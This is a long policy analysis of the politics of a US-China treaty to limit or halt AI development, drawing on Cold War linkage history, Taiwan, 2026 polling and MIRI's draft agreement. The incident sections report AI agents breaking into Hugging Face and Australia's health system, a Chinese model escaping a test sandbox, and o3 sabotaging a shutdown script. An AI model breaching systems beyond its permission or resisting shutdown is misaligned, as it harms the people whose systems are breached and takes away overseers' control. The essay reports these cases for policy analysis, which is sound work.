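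Emigration figures only partly support Kissinger. The largest fall came in 1974, before the condition was law, although Moscow could see it coming. Emigration reached a new peak in 1979 with the condition in force, then collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when relations were bad for other reasons. It seems to have followed the general state of relations more than the amendment. Jackson's clearest success came within months of introducing the condition, when Moscow could still drop the exit tax quietly and hope for the trade agreement. By 1975, giving way would have meant publicly accepting American conditions on how it treated its own citizens.

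The quarrel did not end arms control. According to the CIA's *Soviet Union Eastern Europe*, Soviet commentators quickly reassured the West that Moscow was still committed to détente. Work on SALT II continued for another four years.

The condition also remained in force long after the US government began finding Russia in full compliance in 1994. Congress did not lift it until December 2012, and then only in a bill that also sanctioned Russian officials. Congress named the sanctions after Sergei Magnitsky, who had died in a Moscow jail after accusing officials of tax fraud. The bill passed the House by 365 votes to 43 and the Senate by 92 to 4. Russia retaliated by banning Americans from adopting Russian children.

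Jackson's condition also applied to China, but presidents waived it every year from 1980. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, members of Congress repeatedly tried to stop the waivers or add conditions. Pregelj notes that every attempt to disapprove a waiver failed. In 1993 Bill Clinton tried presidential linkage, ordering that the next renewal depend on progress in human rights. A year later he renewed China's tariff status despite insufficient progress and dropped the link.

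### Reagan's two tracks

Ronald Reagan pressed Moscow on emigration and arms at the same meetings without making one depend on the other. In early 1983 he asked Dobrynin to let out a group of Pentecostal Christians who had been living in the American embassy in Moscow since 1978. Reagan promised not to boast if Moscow agreed, and the families left that year. At Reykjavik in 1986 his delegation gave the Soviets a list of about 1,200 Jews waiting to leave. On 6 December 1987 some 200,000 people marched in Washington for Soviet Jews. Two days later Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which contains no promise on emigration.

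Reagan's method may not have caused the rise in emigration that followed, since Gorbachev was loosening many controls for his own reasons. Jackson's condition also remained in force, so Moscow still had a trade incentive to let people leave. Reagan could leave human rights out of the treaty partly because few senators suspected him of being soft on communism. A president with less of a reputation for toughness on China would face more pressure to include human rights demands in an agreement.

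### What senators could attach to an AI deal

Beijing already treats its dispute with Washington over AI as one part of a larger relationship. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi discussed trade, then drugs and fraud, then human control of AI, and then Taiwan. The two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the whole relationship. If that plan includes AI commitments, members of Congress will want to know what else is in it.

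Trade would be the easiest issue to link to an AI agreement, because the trade truce expires soon, on 10 January 2027. Beijing had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics and weapons, only until late November 2026. The two governments have also discussed tariff cuts on $30 billion of each other's goods but had set no starting date when the Shenzhen talks ended, according to The Straits Times. Ron Wyden, who is in line to chair the Senate Finance Committee, accuses China of failing to buy promised farm goods and withholding rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. If an AI agreement came with tariff cuts, his committee would claim a part in approving it, and he could demand that China first buy the farm goods and release the rare earths.

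Ten senators have written to Trump, urging him to seek the release of pastors and other believers whom Beijing has detained. Chuck Grassley of Iowa, Ted Budd of North Carolina and Tim Kaine of Virginia led the letter, IANS reported in September. Seven of the ten are Republicans, including James Lankford, Ted Cruz and Tim Scott, and all seven will sit in the new Senate. If those seven made the prisoners' release a condition of their consent to an AI treaty, and Beijing refused, a president with every Democratic vote would still need eleven of the other 37 Republicans.

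Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, would be more likely to raise China's harassment of its critics abroad. Republican senators blocked his resolution condemning it during Xi's visit to the United States, although it had cleared committee. The issue is connected to AI limits because a halt would bring Chinese inspectors into the United States. Merkley could reasonably ask for restrictions on where they travel and whom they contact, and Beijing could accept these more easily than a demand about prisoners in China.

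None of these senators has threatened to hold up an AI agreement, and signing a letter takes much less work than what Jackson did. He pursued his condition for more than two years and was preparing to run for president in 1976. A senator planning to run in 2028 might do the same.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is a self-governing island that China claims as its territory. The United States has had no formal diplomatic relations with it since 1979, but it sells Taiwan weapons under the Taiwan Relations Act of that year. The act commits Washington to make available the arms Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability", in amounts that the president and Congress decide "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan". It sets no quantity or deadline and does not oblige American forces to fight. In 1982 Reagan added the Six Assurances, which Congress never made law. They include statements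 that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales or to set a date for ending them.

Beijing could ask for something on Taiwan in return for accepting limits on AI, and the least demanding request would be a change of wording. According to Xinhua, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States "does not support" Taiwan independence. American officials have used that phrase for decades, and it leaves the outcome to the two sides. Beijing would prefer "opposes", which would commit Washington against independence even if the Taiwanese chose it. Xi urged Trump to take that position in September, but Trump did not do so, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*. Even the old phrase has value in Beijing. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University called it an important part of the Shenzhen talks in an interview with Global Times (2026).

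A concession on arms sales to Taiwan would be a larger request. Trump approved $11 billion in weapons for Taiwan in December 2025 but is holding a second package of about $14 billion, which includes Patriot missiles, an air-defence radar and a command system. Singleton (2026) recounts in *Trump plays a dangerous game, bargaining with Taiwan's defense* that in May Trump called it a "very good negotiating chip" and said that approval "depends on China". Administration officials attribute the hold to the munitions needs of the war with Iran. Doshi argues in *Trump Shouldn't Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales* that this explanation is weak because the weapons would not come from American stocks and would not arrive for years. Beijing might ask Trump to extend the hold, to consult it before future sales or to set an end date for them.

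The act's wording makes any such trade hard to defend, since a sale delayed for the sake of an AI agreement would not depend "solely" on Taiwan's needs. But Congress has no direct way to enforce that wording, because it can block an arms sale the president proposes but cannot propose one itself. If the president wanted senators' support for an AI deal, they could demand the weapons in return.

Many members of Congress would link AI limits with China to Taiwan. Before the Beijing summit, two Republican and six Democratic senators told Trump in the *Bipartisan Letter to President Trump on Taiwan* (U.S. Senate, 2026) that support for Taiwan was "not up for negotiation". Later that month, senators from both parties proposed a resolution backing arms sales to Taiwan, according to *Senators pitch bipartisan affirmation of US-Taiwan ties amid arms sale pause* (Chalfant, 2026). Pete Ricketts and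 Lankford want Taiwan policy left as it is, according to NOTUS. In the House, the senior Democrats on the foreign affairs, China, intelligence and armed services committees sent Trump a similar warning.

Some of these people are also natural supporters of an AI agreement. Lankford favours talks with Beijing on AI. Chris Van Hollen led the September letter asking Trump to consider a mutual pause, and he had earlier signed the *Bennet-Curtis Letter to Sec. Rubio on Taiwan*. Suppose an AI treaty had the support of all 56 Democrats and 12 Republicans, for a total of 68 votes, one more than it needed. If a concession on Taiwan lost three of the Democrats and four of the Republicans, the remaining 61 votes could still end a filibuster on an ordinary bill, but the treaty would fail.

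The AI limits could lose the same votes even if no bargain had been struck. The arms package is publicly on hold, but only Trump and a few advisers know why. If he signed limits on AI during the hold, after calling the weapons a negotiating chip, senators would have good reason to suspect a bargain. He could deny it, but the lack of a report to Congress would not support his denial, because the law that requires the State Department to report non-binding agreements covers written texts and not spoken understandings. Republicans who disliked the AI limits for other reasons would find Taiwan a more respectable ground for voting no.

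The best approach would be to formally notify Congress of the Taiwan arms package well before signing anything on AI. The German Marshall Fund suggests starting with a small part of the package and warns that Beijing will be angrier the longer the hold lasts.

Beijing might break off the AI talks in response. In August 2022 it cancelled military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to the island. But the trade truce survived an $11 billion arms sale in December 2025. Officials in Beijing saw that sale as a betrayal, according to Responsible Statecraft, and China held military drills around Taiwan, but Trump still visited Beijing in May.

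The new Congress may act whatever Trump decides. David Sacks, an Asia specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations (not Trump's AI adviser of the same name), thinks Republicans could start to break with the president over the arms package. He also thinks Congress could try to write the Six Assurances into law, according to The Straits Times' *Greater pressure to speed up arms sales to Taiwan possible after midterms*. If Congress did so before AI talks became serious, it would help US negotiators, who could then truthfully tell Beijing that Taiwan could not be part of any deal.

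Negotiators couldn't leave Taiwan out of an AI halt completely, because its factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors would need production records to count the chips, but Beijing would refuse to sign an agreement that treated Taiwan's government as a party. Washington could collect the records through the American Institute in Taiwan, the private body that handles US relations with the island, and pass on only what verification required. Beijing would have to tolerate that arrangement, and senators would have to accept sending China data about Taiwan's most valuable industry.

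### A narrow deal or a broad bargain

The first argument for an agreement on AI alone is that each extra subject makes votes harder to win, because it brings in another committee and another group of senators with something to lose. SALT II negotiations continued after the trade dispute, and the Senate approved Reagan's missile treaty, which did not mention emigration. Adding subjects such as Chinese soybean purchases also would not make data centres easier to inspect, and verification is part of the most important doubt about an agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that top American officials question whether anyone could verify or enforce an AI agreement with China.

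A narrow deal requires Beijing to want limits for their own sake, and there is some evidence that it might. In September China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and an American official told the paper that the article reflected private thinking inside Xi's government.

Supporters of a broad bargain doubt that this is enough. A halt would freeze China in second place, and Beijing also wants relief from chip controls. Linking issues has worked between these governments before, as when Howard Lutnick tied chip sales to rare-earth magnets in 2025. It has also helped leaders get policies adopted at home. Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels. Officials in each country already wanted their own side's policy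 but could not get it adopted without the other country's promise.

Bonn was a bargain between allies about economic policy, and neither side had to give up a commitment like the one to Taiwan. The cases suggest including chip sales in an AI agreement and leaving most other issues out. A halt would require tracking chips anyway, and senators could judge the halt and chip sales in one debate. Tariffs and prisoners could be negotiated separately at the same time, as emigration was under Reagan, but arms for Taiwan should not be negotiated at all. Chip relief alone might be too little for Beijing, particularly if Congress has just banned the sales Beijing wants most.

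Congress can keep its members from adding unrelated conditions to an agreement at the last moment. The Trade Act of 1974, which contained Jackson's condition, also created the *fast track* procedure for trade agreements. Congress sets the negotiating goals in advance and then votes on the finished agreement by a deadline, without amendments. It could do the same for an AI agreement that is passed as an ordinary law. A senator could still try to add a condition on Taiwan or religious prisoners to the goals, but Beijing would learn of it before making its own concessions.

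## The AI incidents of 2026 and whether a crisis changes votes

Senators who would otherwise reject an AI agreement with China might accept one after a disaster. Polling from just before the summer of 2026 makes this plausible. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named it as one of their top two issues. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the poll for the magazine, worried that only a crisis would make more voters care. His colleague Lakshya Jain compared AI to abortion. Polls hadn't shown how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022.

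Four things have to happen for a frightening event to lead to a treaty. Voters have to notice it, blame AI rather than China, and ask for limits on AI rather than better computer security or a stronger American AI. Then the president and Congress have to act before the public moves on. Each step can be likely even if the whole chain is not. If every step had an 80 percent chance once the previous one had happened, the event would lead to a treaty about 41 percent of the time. At 50 percent each, it would do so about 6 percent of the time.

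### What the AI agents did

In July, nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during security tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

OpenAI agents also got into Australia's health system in June and nearly reached private medical records, according to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026). OpenAI didn't discover this until August and told the Australian government in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese phoned Sam Altman to complain. In September, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites.

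Chinese systems caused smaller incidents. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped a closed test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. In the autumn, independent researchers found agents on Tencent's cloud service trying to get past the protections of a Chinese map service while working out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. The researchers found no sign that the agents had reached private systems, according to Thorbecke's *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo*.

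None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone.

### Did voters notice?

Many Americans were already worried before the summer. In May, 71 percent told the Economist/YouGov poll that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The AP-NORC figure in September was 64 percent. The figures come from different pollsters, so they can't establish a decline, but they don't suggest that the summer caused a surge in concern.

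Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had changed little since March.

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was 44 percent among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The summer's incidents can't explain all of the rise, because YouGov had already found overall concern growing in 2025. The pattern also hurts the prospects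 of a treaty, which would need the support of at least eleven Republican senators, because concern has grown mostly among voters whose senators are already the most likely to support limits.

A Politico poll taken on 13–15 September found a smaller divide. Sixty-three percent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, as did about 60 percent of those who had voted for Trump in 2024.

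Few people voted mainly on AI in November. About nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, while about a quarter called AI crucial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026). In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues, with 44 percent of registered voters calling it very important, compared with 84 percent for the economy.

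In an October AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten voters said lowering living costs should be among the new Congress's highest priorities, and about seven in ten said this about ending the war with Iran. About four in ten said it about new AI laws, roughly the same share as for investigating the Trump administration (National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*).

These figures are still much higher than the 6 percent who put AI in their top two issues in June, but the questions are too different to measure a change, because voters can call any number of issues very important but can name only two as their top issues.

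### Whom voters blamed and what they asked for

The summer's incidents gave voters little reason to blame China, since the most serious ones involved American companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. This matters for a treaty because the case for a halt depends much more on the fear that nobody will be able to control the systems, and people who mainly fear misuse can ask for tougher policing of hackers instead.

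Officials can also blame AI without evidence. In mid-November a communications failure grounded flights across the United States for nearly five hours, and Microsoft, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had separate breakdowns within days. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on an unnamed expert's theory that "super intelligence" was overwhelming older systems. The inquiries pointed to unrelated technical faults, including a new router at an aviation radio site, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders later said the outages might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns". If people link AI to failures it did not cause, they may be slower to believe later warnings about AI.

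Most Americans wanted AI developers to slow down and accept rules. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if the standards slowed development. Forty-seven percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

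A Politico poll asked people whether AI developers should pause to reduce the risks because AI was already good enough, or continue because advanced AI could bring important benefits. Respondents favored a pause by 48 percent to 31. Trump's voters favored it by 44 to 40 and Kamala Harris's by 58 to 28, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Support for a pause would probably have been lower if the poll had offered slowing down as a middle option, as Quinnipiac's did.

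Americans wanted caution before the incidents too. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025). In April 2026 a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

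None of these questions mentioned Xi Jinping or Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Voters' beliefs about the AI race could make a deal harder to sell. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that Americans are three times as likely to say China is ahead in AI as to say the United States is, though many were unsure. Someone who believes China is ahead could oppose a halt for fear that it would leave America permanently in second place.

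### What Washington did between July and December

AI companies responded first. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training of new models after their disclosures and largely restarted once they strengthened their safeguards, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, less than seven weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI paused training again in late September, after disclosing the probes of US government sites. Meanwhile, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to control the pace of automated AI development.

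State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry in the second week of September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028.

Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, was also investigating AI companies (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). But Axios reported that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

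The change was clearest among Democrats in Congress. In April Sanders held an event at the Capitol with American and Chinese AI scientists, and Bessent attacked him for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* called Sanders the only prominent politician then seeking serious international cooperation on the risk.

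On 3 September Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. On 12 September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, Sanders asked Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty to pause AI, according to NDTV's *"Pause AI": US Senator To Trump, Xi* (2026). A week later Sanders (2026) appealed to Trump's pride as a dealmaker, calling a treaty "the deal of the century" and comparing it to the one Reagan and Gorbachev made in the 1980s. He did not explain how either country would verify the other's compliance. By 23 September, 17 Democratic senators had asked Trump to consider a mutual pause.

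Sanders also found an ally on the right in Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a populist following. The two were the main speakers at a Washington forum on controlling AI on 15 September, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Bannon holds no office, but he can reach Republican primary voters.

Trump dismissed the alarm at first. On 13 September he said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep the American lead (Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*). He also called fears of losing control a sick conspiracy, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. Five days earlier, Bessent had ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress notes that Bessent's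 reasoning could be grounds for asking China to pause, or could mean that American policy would stay the same whatever China did. By late November Trump was promising "joint guardrails" but had not described them.

The administration has acted more forcefully in private on dangerous models. The Center for American Progress describes a "secret, de facto licensing system" for the most advanced models. The government also used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. The executive order behind the system dates from 2 June, more than a month before the Hugging Face break-in, so the system was not a response to it.

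Congress has passed no law limiting AI development since the incidents. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor, and several lawmakers have introduced bills that would require emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella 2026).

Negotiators moved faster on chips after the Nvidia scandal because the chip bills already had committee texts and a majority. A bill to limit AI development lacked a majority when the agents broke into Hugging Face.

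### Does Beijing fear rogue agents too?

A crisis would also have to change Beijing's position. Representative James Walkinshaw argues that the Communist Party fears rogue agents too, Robles and DiMolfetta report, and Chinese official documents partly support him. China's internet regulator warned in a 2024 framework that future AI might copy itself and seek power, and the 2025 version made preventing loss of control a principle, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The September 2026 version warned of a self-accelerating trend in AI that could exceed human control.

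Chinese leaders don't seem to share the American fear of extinction. The September article by China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, did not mention it. Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China* reports that Chen's main concerns were social stability and cyberattacks. Chinese officials called American warnings "fearmongering". Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "feel the risks" themselves, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

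The Center for American Progress suggests that Beijing may worry most about an American laboratory rushing out a system it can't control. If so, Chinese leaders could want limits on American companies without sharing Sanders's fears. Chinese state television set two conditions for discussing AI rules: the talks should separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and Washington should first prove its rules work on its own companies. The American audits now in preparation could help meet the second condition.

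Walkinshaw's argument best supports an incident channel, since both governments lose if AI agents attack their water systems. A halt also requires both to believe that more capable AI is dangerous in itself, which Beijing has not publicly accepted.

### Which crises have helped agreements

Past crises have both helped and hurt agreements with Moscow.

| Crisis | What happened | Effect on agreements |
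|---|---|---|
| American spy flight, May 1960 | The Soviet Union shot down a U-2 plane over its territory | The Paris summit collapsed that month, along with hopes of an early test ban |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | The two countries came close to nuclear war | The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty eleven months later |
| Invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979 | Soviet troops entered a neighbouring country | Carter withdrew SALT II from the Senate |
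| Chernobyl, April 1986 | A Soviet reactor exploded by accident | Both countries signed a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents five months later |

The crises that made a deal easier showed both governments a danger that neither could escape by getting stronger. The spy flight and the invasion looked like one side seeking an advantage, which made a deal harder for the other side's leaders to defend. The Cuban crisis also began with a deliberate Soviet act, but by the end both leaders were frightened.

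Kennedy also benefited from years of preparation, because American, British and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958. After Chernobyl, governments agreed quickly to measures that required little of them. The Reagan–Gorbachev treaty that Sanders cites took six years from the first talks and was not a response to any one crisis.

### Whose system was it, and was it an accident?

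An AI crisis could involve an American or a Chinese system, and it could be an accident or an attack. The table lists the likely effects.

| | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| American system | Hugging Face and Australia are examples. Congress would probably turn to domestic rules first, while Beijing would have more reason to want limits. | Beijing would probably break off talks, as Moscow did in 1960. |
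| Chinese system | The agents on Tencent's cloud are a minor example. A serious case could win votes for inspections or for tighter chip controls. | Senators would probably want stronger American AI for defence, and a treaty would lose votes. |

An accident in which American AI hurts Americans isn't by itself a reason to negotiate with China. Congress can regulate OpenAI without Beijing's agreement, and several states are already trying to. Treaty supporters would also have to argue that the United States can't safely slow down while China continues, and Bessent uses that same claim as a reason not to pause. But if Chinese AI hurt Americans, no American law could prevent another accident. Washington would need Beijing's cooperation, or it could try to cut off China's access to chips, which China hawks already want.

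AI incidents can be hard to classify by country. In November 2025 Anthropic reported "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its tools in a largely automated campaign against technology firms and government agencies, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025). The case is hard to classify because the system was American and the alleged attackers were Chinese. Trump still cleared the H200 chip for sale to China a month after the disclosure.

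Governments may also be unable to tell an accident from an attack, which is the problem the incident channel is meant to solve. Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Channel 4 News that this prospect was "really terrifying", especially when the two countries trust each other so little.

### What 2026 leaves untested

Five months isn't long enough to rule out a delayed effect. If a response to the Hugging Face break-in took as long as the test ban did after the Cuban crisis, it would come in June 2027. By then the new Congress will have been in session for five months. With the midterms over, members will also have more time for an issue that few voters put first.

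So far, no AI incident is known to have killed people or shut down an essential service for weeks, so nobody knows how American voters would react to one, or whether Republicans would become as worried as Democrats. No Chinese system has seriously harmed Americans, and no American system has publicly harmed China. Either kind of harm would be a better test of whether fear can produce an agreement, because the victims would need something from the other government.

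No frightening AI incident has occurred while the Senate had a treaty to vote on. The incidents of 2026 gave Washington reasons to negotiate, but senators could not vote for limits on Chinese laboratories because the two governments had no treaty text. If a text were ready when a crisis came, a president could ask for a vote within weeks. Without a text, much of the period when voters were paying attention would pass in drafting and negotiation.

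Waiting for a larger event is also dangerous. The less persuasive small accidents are, the more harm an event has to do before it changes enough votes. In the worst case, if people lost control of an AI system, they might not have the eleven months that the test ban took.

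## Presenting a halt as American security: the MIRI draft agreement

A president who wanted a text ready before a crisis could start with one that already exists. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a complete draft agreement for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles and explains which older treaties they borrow from. The researchers want the halt to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades.

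MIRI's leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. Few senators would vote for a halt on that basis today, but the draft agreement also supports an argument for people who worry mainly about China. If superintelligence endangers Americans wherever someone builds it, a halt that binds both the United States and China is a form of national defence.

### What the draft would do

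The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. At first the two would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and oversee a technical body.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times the draft's limit to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, but smaller ones would not. Companies could keep selling their existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations. The technical body could exempt projects such as medical software and self-driving cars.

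Governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared sites open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not do much. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so inspectors could permit only slow cables at sites not meant for training.

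Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, after four years a training run at the legal limit would be as effective as one 81 times larger today. The draft therefore restricts research on better methods for training general AI and on more efficient AI chips.

Countries outside the coalition would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If a country, member or not, seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

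One part of the draft is out of date. The agreement controls training more tightly than use because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could do much to advance AI research. They warn that a halt agreed after the arrival of models that could would also need controls on running them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models OpenAI had already trained, so limits on new training alone would not have stopped them.

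### The clauses a senator would find hardest

| Article | What it would do | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| III and XIV | Give Washington and Beijing a veto each, and let them amend the agreement together | A president could change a treaty without returning to the Senate |
| IV | Require American and Chinese inspectors to approve medium-sized training runs in writing | A Chinese official could stop an American project |
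| VIII and IX | Ban some research, including teaching and publishing it, and let Chinese officials interview American researchers | Free speech and espionage |
| X | Allow surprise inspections only if the Council agrees | Beijing could block inspections of its own sites |
| XII | Forbid reprisals against a member that uses justified force to stop superintelligence | The United States might have to tolerate a Chinese attack on an American data centre |
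| XV | Require a country that leaves to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines | Leaving would mean dismantling an industry |

Article X weakens the security argument most, because a senator who distrusts China will want to inspect the sites that Beijing would rather keep closed. The chemical weapons ban, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, has the opposite default, under which a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. MIRI's draft partly makes up for this by letting each government use its own satellites and informants.

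An alternative text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under this text, a council of fifteen would approve inspections by majority vote, so no country could block one alone. But Russia would have a permanent seat, and the other members could outvote the United States. A simpler fix would let Washington and Beijing each order inspections in the other's territory, up to the MIRI draft's limit of 20 a year.

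Article IV would also create the risk of theft that Senator Blumenthal fears. Companies would have to show the technical body all the code for a medium-sized run, and it would have to share whatever it received with both governments. Negotiators could limit what the body shares to a finding on whether the run was legal, but each government would then have to trust its judgement.

Article XV is meant to keep a later president from abandoning the deal. Countries would have to give a year's notice, twice as long as the ABM Treaty required, and surrender their large chip clusters before leaving. But a president determined to leave could refuse, and nobody could force the United States to hand over its chips without risking war.

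Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaks of secrets, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They accept that the political will for the plan does not yet exist, but expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger. MIRI's *Summary* adds that support is lacking for many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that a near miss or a popular movement could bring that support.

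MIRI also describes a gradual path that would begin with a joint declaration by the two countries against AI attacks on essential services. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems and warn each other before large training runs. Verified limits on training would come only after these steps. Trump and Xi have agreed in principle to a channel for incidents but have not announced any exchange of reports or notice of training runs.

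### The security argument and its critics

The most direct attack on AI limits is *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank near Washington. Michaela Dodge also wrote the 2026 paper against the nuclear test ban, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the middle section, which contains most of their argument about verification.

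The case for a halt begins with the claim that superintelligence would endanger Americans wherever someone built it. Nobody knows how to make sure such a system would do what its makers want, so an American one could be as dangerous as a Chinese one. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task.

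Opponents can reply that an American system would probably obey Americans and protect them from a Chinese one. Dodge and Hochberg write that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one". But they also describe a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still bypassed the script in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that such systems are developing "a mind of their own". If they are right, a better AI is a doubtful defence because its owner may not control it. But Palisade's test was artificial, and a senator can reasonably expect companies to fix the problem.

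Supporters of a halt also claim that an unchecked race makes disaster more likely. Each company has a reason to hurry if it expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway, and Musk has given this as a reason for joining the race. Stopping alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

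Those who want America to keep its lead think a comfortable lead can make the race safer. If export controls held China back, American companies could slow down before the most dangerous steps. Scher and colleagues cite 2024 essays by Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as examples of this strategy. Dodge and Hochberg think strict controls could preserve the American and allied advantage in chips and chipmaking machines for up to ten years.

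A lead makes the United States safer only if it eventually uses that lead to slow down. Dodge and Hochberg recommend "going as quickly as possible", which would use none of the lead for slowing down. An advantage in chipmaking also doesn't put American models ten years ahead, and if they are only six months ahead, that leaves little time to solve a problem that may take decades.

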